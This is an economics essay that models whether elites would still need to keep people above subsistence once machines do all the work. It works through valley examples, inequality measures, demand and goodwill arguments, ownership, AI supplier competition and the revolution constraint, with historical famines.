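Physical tasks can be surprisingly hard for machines. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a lot of computation. Arithmetic is the reverse, since a sum that takes a basic computer one operation may take a human brain the equivalent of billions. Growiec and colleagues think it may take longer to automate manual work than mental work, and that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of office workers.

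How much manual workers would gain is uncertain. AI would make plans and designs cheaper, which would make people who can carry them out more valuable. But office workers who lost their jobs would look for manual work, and that would push wages down, especially in jobs that take little training.

As long as physical work requires people, an elite has a reason to feed the people who do it, though not necessarily to educate them. That reason would disappear once a robot could do a laborer's work for less than the cost of the laborer's food.

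## What happens to the maximum when workers are not needed

A landlord who depends on tenants loses income when one of them starves, but if machines do all the work, the landlord saves the grain the tenant would have eaten. None of the papers that developed the subsistence limit compares these two cases, although doing so takes only simple arithmetic.

Milanovic and colleagues had no reason to consider population size, because it cancels out of their formula. But it cancels only if average income stays the same when the population changes, which is roughly true when people do the work but not when machines do.

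### Two valleys with the same harvest

Take the 100 people again, with a subsistence minimum of 10 sacks each, a harvest of 2,000 sacks and one landlord. In the labor valley, each person produces 20 sacks (including the landlord, to keep the sums simple). In the machine valley, machines produce 2,000 sacks however many people live there. If N people are alive, the landlord's maximum income is the harvest minus 10 sacks for each of the N − 1 others:

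labor valley: 20N − 10(N − 1) = 10N + 10

machine valley: 2,000 − 10(N − 1) = 2,010 − 10N

| People alive (N) | Landlord's maximum, labor valley | Landlord's maximum, machine valley |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,010 sacks | 1,010 sacks |
| 50 | 510 sacks | 1,510 sacks |
| 14 | 150 sacks | 1,870 sacks |
| 2 | 30 sacks | 1,990 sacks |
| 1 | 20 sacks | 2,000 sacks |

Each tenant adds 10 sacks to the landlord's maximum in the labor valley and subtracts 10 in the machine valley. The landlord therefore has a reason to keep the tenants alive in the labor valley, but a reason not to in the machine valley. None of the usual measures shows this difference, because with 100 people alive both valleys have the same average income, maximum Gini and maximum elite share.

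More generally, each person changes the elite's maximum by the amount their work adds to output, minus the subsistence minimum of 10 sacks. A person whose work adds less than 10 sacks therefore lowers the maximum, as in the earlier example with machines and fixed land.

The labor valley example unrealistically assumes that there is always enough land for another tenant. Suppose instead that the land is fixed and that 99 tenants produce the 2,000 sacks, with the same exponents as in the earlier example. Each extra worker adds less than the last. The landlord's maximum peaks at about 1,350 sacks with about 314 workers, and each worker beyond that lowers it. Highland landlords who had more tenants than they wanted were in a similar position. Extra workers could therefore lower the maximum in the past too, but only locally, and people whom one landlord didn't want could usually find work somewhere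 else. Full automation could make the effect of an extra worker negative everywhere.

The machine valley example is also too simple, because real machines wear out and must be replaced. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes three questions that the example treats as one: whether machines can do the work, whether automation can finance its own expansion, and whether human labor still matters economically. If replacing worn-out machines takes 500 sacks a year, the landlord's maximum falls to 510 sacks with 100 people alive and 1,370 with 14, and each tenant still reduces it by 10 sacks.

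The sign could change back if the tenants contributed something other than work. In the paper's model, for example, workers can help finance automation. A landlord who relied on tenants' savings to buy machines would have to leave them more than subsistence, since people at subsistence have nothing to save.

A population can also shrink without anyone starving, if people emigrate or have fewer children. The landlord's maximum rises by 10 sacks whether a tenant dies, leaves or is never born, although these events are very different morally.

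### Why the Gini stops tracking harm

In the machine valley, the maximum Gini is:

maximum Gini = (1 − 10N / 2,000) × (1 − 1/N)

The first bracketed term is the share of the harvest that nobody needs for survival, and it grows as people die. The second shrinks because the landlord becomes a larger fraction of the population, and the Gini can't be very high among very few people. The maximum Gini rises until about 14 people are left, because the growing surplus has the larger effect, and then falls.

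| People alive | Average income | Maximum Gini among the living | Maximum Gini if the dead count as having no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 sacks | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 40 sacks | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| 14 | 143 sacks | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 1,000 sacks | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 sacks | 0% | 99.0% |

With two people alive, the maximum Gini is the same as it was with 100, although 98 tenants have died. When the last tenant dies, the maximum Gini drops to zero, which normally means perfect equality. The extraction ratio is no more informative, because if the landlord always takes the maximum, it is 100% with 100 people alive, with 14 and with two.

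The maximum elite share at least keeps rising, from about 50% with 100 people alive to 93% with 14. But it would also be 93% if all 100 people had survived and become seven times richer. Average income rises from 20 sacks to 143 in both cases, so mass death looks like economic growth. The two are much harder to confuse in the labor valley, where the harvest shrinks along with the population and average income stays at 20.

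Poverty statistics have the same flaw. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that all the commonly used measures fall when a poor person dies.

Epidemics have probably produced such false improvements. The plague of 1630 killed about 40% of the people in the Republic of Venice. Between 1600 and 1650, the share of households without property fell from 3.9% to 2.3%. Among households with some property, the share with less than a quarter of the median wealth fell from 19.4% to 11.6%. Alfani doubts that the survivors were better off, since real wages in northern Italy had not risen and the largest fortunes were well protected from being split up. He thinks it more likely the poor had died in greater numbers. Economics Observatory's *How do large scale pandemics affect inequality* describes a similar effect in the cholera epidemics of the nineteenth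 century, which were much deadlier in poor and crowded districts.

Deaths from cholera probably reduced measured inequality, but deaths in the machine valley raise it until few people are left, partly because the landlord takes all the grain the dead would have eaten. Suppose instead that 50 people die and the 49 surviving tenants share that grain. The actual Gini falls slightly, from 49.5% to 48.5%, while the maximum rises to 73.5%. The deaths of half the population therefore reduce the extraction ratio, and with it measured exploitation, from 100% to 66%.

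Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy is to keep counting people who died early until they would have reached a normal age, such as 80. For example, a village might always have one rich person and one poor person alive, with the rich living to 80 and the poor dying at 40. In an ordinary survey, half the villagers are poor. Kanbur and Mukherjee's method also counts the last poor person who died, who would still be under 80, so two-thirds are poor.

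The last column of the table applies this idea to the Gini, which Kanbur and Mukherjee did not do. It also assigns the dead an income of zero, whereas Kanbur and Mukherjee would in principle use the income each person would have had if they had lived. Calculated this way, the maximum Gini rises with every death.

But the correction is temporary, because people drop out of the count 80 years after their birth and those who were never born don't enter it. A century after the tenants died, even the corrected Gini would show a small and prosperous valley. For a society that no longer needs its workers, population and death rates are therefore at least as important as any measure of inequality.

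### What it would mean for the limit to survive

People who ask whether the subsistence limit would survive full automation could have three different claims in mind.

The arithmetic behind the limit holds for any living population. If 100 people are alive, including the landlord, and each needs 10 sacks, the landlord can have at most 1,010 sacks from a harvest of 2,000. Machines can change these numbers by making the harvest larger or food cheaper, but they don't change the calculation. The calculation doesn't protect anyone, because it still applies if only 14 of the 100 survive.

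Elites also had an economic reason to stay within the limit. Feeding a tenant takes 10 sacks in both valleys, but it brings in 20 in the labor valley and nothing in the machine valley. When labor is no longer needed, that reason disappears. The landlord may still have other reasons to feed people, such as a need for customers or some goodwill toward them.

Finally, society could continue across generations only if extraction stayed within the subsistence limit. When people did the work, the elite lost their income if the workers died. In the machine valley, the elite keep their income even if the tenants die, because the harvest doesn't shrink.

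If workers are not needed, a society still can't last unless enough people subsist to produce the next generation, but it may no longer need everyone to subsist. Those who do could all belong to the elite. One landlord would be too few, but a class of thousands of extraordinarily rich people, which Milanovic's essay on AI considers possible, might be enough.

### When the elite still needs some workers

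Suppose the landlord needs 20 tenants to operate the machines and does not need the other 79. Each operator is responsible for 100 sacks, so the harvest is still 2,000. If everyone stays alive, the landlord's maximum is again 1,010.

If an operator dies and nobody can take over, the landlord loses 100 sacks of grain and saves 10, so the maximum falls by 90. If one of the other 79 tenants dies, the maximum rises by 10, and if all 79 die, it rises to 1,800. The landlord's need for labor therefore protects only the 20 operators. Average income is 20 sacks, the same as in the labor valley, so the average doesn't show that four-fifths of the tenants have lost their economic value to the landlord.

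Even the operators are not safe as individuals, because the landlord would lose nothing when one died if any of the 79 could do the job. This gives the landlord a reason to keep some replacements alive. Feeding one spare person takes 10 sacks a year and saves a harvest of 100 sacks if an operator dies. That is worthwhile if the chance of needing the spare is more than 10% a year, so the landlord might feed a few of the 79 but not all of them.

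Families could extend the protection much further. If each operator supports three of the others, the landlord has to supply 40 sacks per operator, or the operators will share their food and become too weak to work. The landlord still gains 60 sacks from each operator, so feeding the whole family is worthwhile. This protects 60 of the 79 others, but not the 19 with no tie to anyone the landlord needs. The protection lasts only as long as the landlord can't find equally good operators without families.

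An elite may need people who produce nothing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states depend on people to staff their security forces. If the machines ran themselves but the landlord needed 20 guards, the subsistence limit would protect the guards as it protects the operators.

The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed some two to three million people, shows how unequal such protection can be. In *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, Ó Gráda (2010) describes how the authorities put Calcutta ahead of the rest of the province because up to a million workers there produced more than half of India's war-related output. To secure food for the city's "priority classes", officials seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around Calcutta. Many essential workers received part of their pay in rice, often enough to feed their immediate families. In coastal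 districts, the authorities removed rice and destroyed boats to keep them from Japanese invaders, ruining many fishermen and boatmen.

Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet for food shipments, arguing in part that famine would harm the war effort. The cabinet offered very little. Amery then wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill might be right that starvation in Bengal mattered less to the war than starvation in Greece, but he thought Churchill gave too little weight to Britain's sense of responsibility toward its empire.

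Bengal was not a case of automation, and the usefulness of workers doesn't fully explain who starved. Rural Bengalis were needed, since they grew the rice the province depended on. Officials also spent months blaming hoarders and denying a real shortage. But the authorities clearly gave priority to people whose work they needed at that moment, and the famine was worst outside the city where most of those people worked.

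Partial automation might be less stable than the example suggests, because the number of operators could keep falling. Milanovic expects service workers whom AI can't yet replace to live on low to moderate wages, under a permanent threat of joining the surplus population. He thinks a surplus population of 15 or 20% of the labor force would already create political problems, and in the valley it is 80%.

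### Growth compared with the loss of labor

Growth can raise the maximum elite share almost to 100% even if every worker is still needed. In rich countries, where subsistence takes up about 4% of income, Irarrázaval puts the maximum at 96%. The valley would reach that level with a harvest of 25,000 sacks.

| | Harvest of 2,000 sacks | Harvest of 25,000 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's maximum with all 99 tenants alive | 1,010 sacks (50.5% of the harvest) | 24,010 sacks (96%) |
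| Landlord's maximum with no tenants, if machines do the work | 2,000 sacks | 25,000 sacks |
| What the landlord gains if the tenants die | 990 sacks, or 98% more income | 990 sacks, or 4% more income |

In the poor valley, a landlord who no longer needs the tenants could almost double the maximum by letting them die. In the rich valley, the landlord would gain only 4%, because growth has already produced most of the increase in the maximum that AI could. Growth therefore greatly reduces the proportion the landlord gives up by keeping people alive. But it doesn't give the landlord a reason to keep them alive, and the tenants would die without those 990 sacks.

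In a rich country, far more income is above subsistence than below it. The top 1% receives about 16% of income and could receive up to 96% while leaving everyone else enough to survive. Part of that 80-point gap probably exists because employers need healthy, educated workers, and those workers can quit or strike. If AI removed that need, the elite could take much more before anyone starved. The extraction ratio would measure the increase accurately because the population would be unchanged.

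In poor countries, the top 1% also receives about 16% of income, but its maximum is only about 50%. An elite that no longer needed workers could therefore push people below subsistence by taking another 34% of national income, compared with another 80% in a rich country.

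## Customers, costs and goodwill as limits

Owners who no longer need workers might still need customers. They might also feed everyone simply because it has become cheap. Either reason could keep people above the subsistence minimum even if nobody forced the owners to share.

### Do owners need customers?

One argument is that owners have to keep the public's income up for their own sake. If everyone lost their wages to automation, nobody could buy what the machines produced, and the owners would go bankrupt along with their workers. People often illustrate this with Henry Ford, who supposedly raised his workers' pay so that they could afford his cars.

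The argument fails in the machine valley, where one landlord owns machines that harvest 2,000 sacks. If the landlord gives each of the 99 tenants 20 coins and sells them grain at one coin a sack, they can buy 1,980 sacks. The landlord then has every coin back but 1,980 fewer sacks, so the sales have made the landlord poorer. Customers benefit an owner only if they pay with something the owner couldn't otherwise have, such as their labor or land.

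Unlike the landlord, real owners each sell only a few kinds of goods and face fixed costs of mass production that only a large market can cover, so the argument might still hold for them. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) includes both differences in a model in which AI destroys the middle class.

### Saint-Paul's model

People in the model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out, so richer people buy more kinds of goods rather than more of the same ones. Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, also has a modern method. It takes less ordinary labor per unit but requires a team of skilled workers regardless of output, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good. Prices stay at the cost of the old method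 because an oligarch who charged more would lose customers to producers using it.

AI then replaces the skilled teams. Each oligarch saves on salaries, but those workers were the middle class, the only large group that could afford more than necessities.

In a made-up example, each of 100 workers earns $10 for ordinary labor, and 50 of them earn another $10 for their skills. Each of 20 mass-produced goods sells for $1 and takes 40 cents' worth of ordinary labor to make. Each oligarch pays $25 for a skilled team.

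| | No AI | AI, no basic income | AI, with a basic income of $10 paid from profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' incomes | 50 have $20, 50 have $10 | All have $10 | All have $20 |
| Profit on each of the 10 necessities | $35 | $60 | $10 |
| Profit on each of the 10 luxuries | $5 | $0 | $10 |
| Oligarchs' total profit after tax | $400 | $600 | $200 |

Without a basic income, AI wipes out half the industries but raises total profits by half. Makers of necessities still sell to everyone and no longer pay for skilled teams, while makers of luxuries lose all their customers. Luxury makers would do best with both AI and a basic income, but the basic income requires an 83% tax on profits, which cuts the profit on each necessity from $60 to $10.

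The outcome therefore depends on who has political power. If one luxury producer decides policy, Saint-Paul finds that this oligarch allows AI and sets a basic income just high enough for people to afford the product. The oligarch blocks AI only if the state can't collect enough tax. If all the oligarchs compete to pay politicians for favors, politicians choose the policy with the highest total profit, so they allow AI and provide no basic income. This can change if oligarchs value staying in business for its own sake, because the luxury producers will then pay more to keep AI out.

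The reason, according to Saint-Paul's (2024) slides on the same model, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy*, is that a dollar given to the people can't raise profits by more than a dollar. In the slides' example, a basic income costing $1,000 raises pre-tax profits by only $600, because making the extra goods takes $400 of labor.

The oligarchs spend their profits on goods made by that labor. The workers have $1,000 worth of ordinary labor to sell. Without AI, $600 of it goes into goods for the workers and $400 into goods for the oligarchs. With AI and no basic income, $400 goes into goods for the workers and $600 into goods for the oligarchs, as the people who used to make luxuries for the middle class now make them for the oligarchs.

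The workers in this model keep their ordinary wage because production still requires ordinary labor. Under full automation they would lose that wage too, and without a basic income even the makers of necessities would lose their mass market. But paying people to buy things would still cost the owners as a group more than it brought in.

### When competition hurts the owners too

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms can automate so much that owners and workers both end up worse off than if firms had automated less. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces the revenue of every firm in the industry.

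With some of the paper's illustrative values, a worker costs $100 and the AI that replaces them costs $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income, leaving them $70 worse off. They used to spend half of their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only $5 of that loss. Automation also has integration costs, which rise with each additional task. Under the paper's assumptions about these costs, the firms automate 65% of tasks, although 35% would maximize their combined profits. Their extra profit from automation is about a quarter of what it would have been at 35%.

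The loss to owners depends on the assumption that they spend none of their income on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners do buy those products. They also measure losses in money, which they note understates what people gain when AI makes goods cheaper.

Even if firms lose sales when automation leaves workers with less to spend, that loss wouldn't protect workers. Each firm does better by automating, no matter what its rivals do, so an agreement to hold back would collapse unless someone enforced it. A monopolist would hold back, because all the lost sales would be its own. The need for customers therefore restrains automation least in competitive industries, where each firm bears only a small share of the lost sales it causes.

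### Owners as their own customers

Owners could also replace their lost customers by selling to one another or by investing, using machines to build more machines, power stations or laboratories. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a third possibility, in which owners no longer need to sell anything. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars to pay for food, clothes and servants. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow its food and cotton and do its cleaning.

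Complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely, at least for a long time. Carvalho himself reports that one company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, using equipment that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. A family with a robot factory would still have to buy chips. His other suggestion, a club of owners who trade essential resources among themselves, is more plausible, and its members wouldn't need mass customers either.

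Moving production away from consumer goods could be expensive. Consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the American economy, and a company that makes cheap shoes can't quickly switch to making rockets. Until its shareholders had moved their money elsewhere, they would have good reason to want the public to keep some income. That might protect people for years, but the protection would weaken as owners found other uses for their capital.

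The demand argument would be correct if owners ran out of things they wanted, because their machines would then sit idle without other buyers. But in that case the owners would also give up nothing by running the machines for everyone else.

### When support costs almost nothing

Keeping the 99 tenants alive takes 990 sacks a year, which is 49.5% of a harvest of 2,000 sacks but about 0.5% of a harvest of 200,000. A landlord who cared only slightly about the tenants might let them starve when the harvest is 2,000 sacks but readily feed them when it is 200,000.

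The richer the landlord is, the smaller the share of income needed to feed everyone. A landlord willing to give up 1% of total income would feed everyone once the harvest reached 99,000 sacks. A harvest of 2,000 sacks would take almost 200 years to grow that large at 2% a year, and about 21 years at 20%. If people lost their wages early in that period, they would need a more generous landlord or some other source of support until the harvest was large enough.

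Goodwill is more likely to keep the tenants fed when there are several owners. If ten owners share a harvest of 200,000 sacks equally, any one of them could feed all 99 tenants with about 5% of their own income. If each owner independently has an even chance of being willing to do this, the chance that nobody is willing is less than one in a thousand, compared with one in two with a single owner. Owners who share the same ideas and social circle wouldn't decide independently, so the real difference would be smaller.

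Generous owners would fall far behind ruthless ones if support took half of their income, but not if it took 0.5%. If two owners earn returns of up to 20% a year and reinvest everything except the 0.5% of income that one gives away, the giver will be at most about 8% poorer after a century.

Foreign aid gives some idea of what people do when helping is cheap. The governments of rich countries gave about 0.33% of national income in 2024, less than half the 0.7% target the United Nations adopted in 1970. Hundreds of millions of people still lived in extreme poverty. Wars and bad governments can also keep aid from reaching people, and much aid has other purposes. But these figures make it hard to conclude that people who can easily afford to help will always do enough.

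Aid can also stop suddenly. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of the programs of its main aid agency within a few months. People at the subsistence minimum have no savings, so they might not survive one bad year. If voluntary support had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

### Land and energy have other uses

The 0.5% figure assumes that growth makes everything more plentiful, including what people need to survive. But feeding the tenants might always take 5% of the valley's land, however productive the machines become at other things. If landowners receive 30% of all income, as in the earlier example with fixed land, the landlord gives up rent worth 1.5% of income to feed the tenants, so the food costs at least that much. If land became so scarce that it earned nearly all income, the cost would approach 5%.

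So the cost of support may stop falling long before it reaches zero. But even 5% is far less than 49.5%, and better farming could reduce the land needed for food. If this objection is right, goodwill would be more expensive but still affordable.

Owners' wants could grow as well. A landlord with 200,000 sacks might plan a project that takes 300,000, and would then see every sack given to a tenant as delaying it. People usually care less about an extra sack the more they have, which favors the tenants. But that may be less true of owners who want to outdo one another, since doubling what they have doesn't help if their rivals double theirs too.

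### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho doubts that any goodwill would survive. His essay explores what he calls a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and he allows that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

The scenario begins with a concentration of power. Governments that want growth and fear China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The AI companies then buy up suppliers and customers. Once other firms have dismissed their staff and rebuilt their operations around AI, the AI companies can raise prices and take most of the profit.

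AI and robots also end the mutual dependence of capital and labor. Feudal lords were violent and exploitative, but they needed peasants, stewards and blacksmiths, and they lived among them. Carvalho thinks owners who need nobody would lose their reason to pay for public schools, health care or a basic income. They would also meet fewer people outside their own class and so feel less sympathy for them. If they produced everything at home, there would be few sales or wages for a government to tax. At the extreme, they might see no reason for most people to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

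Meanwhile, people become less capable. In Carvalho's example, a coding system advanced from beating about half of the entrants in programming contests to beating 85%. Students who hear about this may decide not to learn to code. The next group of entrants is then weaker, so the same system might beat 95% of them without having improved. Children would also grow up with fewer skilled adults to learn from.

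Rich countries already support many people who don't work, which weakens the inference that elites will stop supporting people once they no longer depend on their labor. Carvalho cites research finding that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits. Most recipients had retired, but they could vote and had paid into the system while they worked, so their case doesn't show what would happen to people with no work history and no political power.

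The loss of sympathy is plausible but hard to predict. Nineteenth-century Britons campaigned against slavery in colonies they had never seen, while feudal lords treated peasants harshly despite living among them. Carvalho offers no evidence on how much giving depends on personal contact.

His point about energy is correct but limited. A tenth of a hectare of good farmland can feed one person on a plain diet. Solar panels on the same plot would produce roughly 10 kilowatts on average, about 90 times the energy in a subsistence ration and enough to run one server with eight AI chips. An owner who valued people only for their work would prefer the server.

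But efficiency gives an owner a reason to take the plot only if there is nowhere better to put the panels. Solar panels work in deserts, where wheat doesn't grow, so machines could expand a long way before they needed people's farmland. An owner who values people's lives even a little also wouldn't judge them by the energy they use. The energy argument therefore applies only if owners are indifferent to people and good land runs short.

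The evidence on skills is mixed, and some of it comes from the essay itself. After an AI system beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, in 2016, Lee retired, but other players studied its moves and improved. In 2023 a human player beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. If skills did collapse, however, people would not only lose their jobs but also find it harder to grow food and build houses for one another, which they might have to do if the owners abandoned them.

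Carvalho proposes three remedies. He wants competition authorities to consider who controls the economy, as well as consumer prices. He shows how one investor could control companies worth $300 billion through a chain of 51% stakes, while being entitled to only about 30% of their profits. He would also choose some legislators by lottery, to make it harder for the rich to decide who governs. And he wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, since they might otherwise have to depend on American companies they can't easily tax.

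Carvalho's first remedy, cheap AI offered by many companies, doesn't solve the central problem in his argument. He expects it to reduce the AI companies' power, but he says owners would still have little need for workers. The winners would be people who already had capital and connections. A national AI system has a similar limitation, because it could keep income inside a country without giving any of it to the poor.

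### If people own the machines

A tenant who owns part of the machines doesn't depend on the landlord's kindness or need for customers. If the harvest is 2,000 sacks, the 99 tenants would have to own 49.5% of the valley's land and machines to live on the income. If it is 200,000 sacks, about 0.5% would be enough, provided they shared it equally.

Current ownership is close to that threshold for many people. The poorest half of American households own around 1% of the country's corporate shares. If all income came from capital and people owned it in the same proportions as these shares, the average person in that half would have 2% of the national average income. In 2000, that would have been about 1.6 times the $300 subsistence minimum that Milanovic and colleagues use, but far too little under the American budgets from 1935, which put the minimum four to seven times higher than in poor countries.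 Many people own no shares and would have no income.

Companies are unlikely to fix this by voluntarily giving workers shares. In the seven-firm example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that gives its workers a dollar of profit gets back only about 7 cents in extra sales, because the workers spend half of the dollar on the industry's product and that spending is split among all seven firms.

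Equal ownership also tends to become unequal. Suppose everyone starts with the same amount of capital, and in each generation a random half of people double theirs while the other half lose half. After three generations, the luckiest eighth owns just over half of everything, even though nobody was greedier or more talented. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses this kind of random growth to model how wealth concentrates. People in financial trouble may also have to sell their capital, as small farmers in Byzantium sold their land to large landowners. Widespread ownership would protect people for longer if they could not sell all their capital.

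### Competition among AI suppliers

If many companies sold similar AI systems, none could charge much more than the systems cost to run. That would reduce the companies' profits, but the money would not necessarily go to ordinary people. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential tasks, computers, robots and other physical capital will become the bottleneck, and the share of income going to the owners of that capital will rise toward 100%. Ownership of physical capital is less concentrated than ownership of AI but much more concentrated than the ability to work.

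Models of partial automation differ on whether competition among AI sellers helps workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026), a monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so firms use less of it and the wages of workers it can replace fall less. The monopoly also makes the economy smaller. When AI first spreads, even a large tax on the monopolist's profits would raise too little to compensate the workers who lose, but later the profits become large enough.

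Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. Cheap AI can leave displaced workers earning less than before. If the supplier then raises its price, the workers' wages can fall again, because the industry that uses AI shrinks and employs fewer of them. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". Capping the supplier's price per use isn't enough, because the supplier can raise its fixed access fee instead.

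The two models differ mainly in what expensive AI does to employers. Jackson and Kanik assume it makes workers more attractive by comparison. Athey and Scott Morton allow for an industry so dependent on AI that a higher price hurts its remaining workers too. Both assume displaced workers can find other jobs, so neither describes an economy in which no one needs their labor.

In the valley with fixed land, where machines do exactly what people do, competition among machine suppliers would make workers worse off. Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to rent a machine, so whenever competition lowered that rent, wages would fall too, and the landowners would keep the difference.

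## Revolt and repression as a limit

The tenants in the valley outnumber the landlord 99 to one. Even if the landlord has no use for their work or spending and no sympathy for them, they could still try to take the land and machines by force. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call what a group can do to others by force its de facto political power. De jure power comes from political institutions such as elections. People without a vote have only de facto power, but it can still limit extraction if the elite believes that taking too much would start a revolt.

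### The revolution constraint

In *Democratic Politics*, a later part of the same book, Acemoglu and Robinson work out how much an elite can take before it provokes a revolt. Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. If the majority revolts, it wins and divides everything among its members, but the upheaval destroys a fraction d of the society's income.

After a revolt, the majority has 1 − d of the old income. Without one, it has whatever the elite doesn't take. Revolt therefore pays when:

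elite's share of income > d

Under the revolution constraint, an elite that wants to avoid revolt must leave the majority at least as much as its members could expect to get by revolting.

The lower of the subsistence and revolt limits caps what the landlord can take. Suppose a revolt in the valley would permanently destroy 40% of the 2,000-sack harvest. The tenants would have 1,200 sacks to share afterward, so the landlord can keep at most 800 without making revolt attractive, well below the 1,010 that the subsistence limit allows. If a revolt would destroy 60%, the tenants would get only about 8 sacks each and some would starve, so the landlord could take the full 1,010.

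Subsistence takes a smaller share of income as a society gets richer, which is why the maximum elite share in rich countries is about 96%. The revolution constraint, however, stays at 40% whatever the size of the harvest, as long as a revolt would destroy the same fraction of it. In a rich country, fear of revolt could therefore protect far more of people's income than the subsistence limit does.

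### When revolt might fail

The model assumes that an attempted revolution always succeeds, as Acemoglu (2024) states explicitly in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides. It therefore leaves out the most obvious reason not to revolt, which is the risk of failure.

A simple extension, which is in neither the slides nor the book, gives revolt a chance of success p and leaves failed rebels with nothing. The majority can then expect p(1 − d) from revolting, so the most the elite can take is:

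maximum elite share = 1 − p(1 − d)

| Chance that revolt succeeds (p) | Maximum elite share if revolt destroys 40% of income |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 5% | 97% |

In a rich country with a 96% subsistence limit, fear of revolt restricts extraction further only if a revolt has more than about a 7% chance of success, so a 5% chance adds nothing. In a poor country where subsistence takes half of income, the chance must be above 83%.

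The success rates of past campaigns give a rough idea of p. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later found that in the 2010s the rates fell to about 34% and 8%. If revolt destroys 40% of income, those declines raise the elite's maximum from 68% to 80% for nonviolent revolt, and from 84% to 95% for violent revolt.

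These figures are illustrative. The studies count campaigns that had already grown large, and a peaceful uprising probably destroys much less than 40% of income. But the chance of success was falling well before governments had today's AI.

The formula also assumes that people care only about their average income. A tenant with 12 sacks would probably not risk death for an even chance of 24, so the landlord could take more than the formula allows. But a tenant with 4 sacks will starve anyway, so he loses little by fighting. Revolt should therefore be most likely when an elite pushes people below subsistence.

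Famines suggest that mass starvation does not necessarily lead to a successful revolt. Neither the Irish famine of the 1840s nor the Bengal famine of 1943 brought down a government. Ireland's one attempted rising, in 1848, ended in a skirmish around a farmhouse. Starving people are weak, and many spend what strength they have looking for food.

Fear of revolt also can't easily explain why elites in rich countries take as little as they do. Even if revolt were certain to succeed, the top 1% could take 40% of income in this example, but it actually takes about 16%.

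### Why people who would gain don't revolt

If the landlord takes the full 1,010 sacks, a successful revolt raises each tenant's income from 10 sacks to about 12. But a tenant who stays home gets the same 12 if the others win, and avoids the danger if they lose. So each tenant does best by leaving the fighting to the others, and if they all reason this way, nobody fights.

Revolutionaries have found ways around this problem. *Democratic Politics* cites the political scientist Samuel Popkin's research on the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam. The Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated and could withhold it from those who didn't, although its leaders favored collective farms. Peasants who received land often went out of their way to warn organizers that French soldiers were nearby. The movement also recruited through small groups that people already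 trusted, such as friendship associations and local insurance schemes.

After discussing such cases, Acemoglu and Robinson set the problem aside and treat the majority as a single player. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea*, objects that you can't infer what a group's members will do from their common interest. This is a serious objection to the revolution constraint, because how much people would gain by winning hardly matters if they can't organize.

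Even people who organize seldom stay organized for long, which makes it harder for an elite to buy them off. Suppose the landlord normally takes 1,010 sacks a year, and the tenants can organize in one year out of ten. In such a year they could revolt, and from then on they would have 1,200 sacks a year instead of 990. If they value each year's grain 5% less than the previous year's, the extra 210 sacks a year are worth 4,200 sacks to them.

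The landlord can offer to share, but will stop once the tenants have dispersed. Even a promise of 1,000 sacks in every year they are organized would be worth only 2,900 sacks to them, so they revolt. If they could organize every other year, 400 sacks in each of those years would be enough to prevent a revolt.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise* (2000). Frequent threats of revolt make an elite's promises believable because the elite will have to keep paying. When threats are rare, the elite may have to offer something more permanent, such as the vote.

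### Does heavy extraction lead to conflict?

Civil wars are common enough that researchers can test whether extraction provokes them. According to a survey that Miguel co-wrote, about a third of all countries had a civil war in the half-century after 1960, and a fifth had at least ten years of civil war.

Milanovic (2013) compared extraction ratios with civil conflicts around the world since 1960. Conflicts lasted longer and had higher casualty rates where the extraction ratio was higher. Serrano (2015) found that among 18 Latin American countries between 1990 and 2013, those with high extraction ratios were more likely to have a lot of social conflict.

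These are correlations, and war can raise the extraction ratio by making a country poorer. If a war cut average income from three times subsistence to twice, a country with a constant Gini of 40% would see its ratio rise from 60% to 80%. Poverty could also contribute to the correlations, because poor countries have more civil wars and have higher extraction ratios than rich countries with the same Gini.

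The length and deadliness of a war are also indirect evidence about the revolution constraint. A long war may mean that the rebels are too angry to give up, or that the elite has a lot to defend. It doesn't show that the elite would have taken less if it had expected a revolt.

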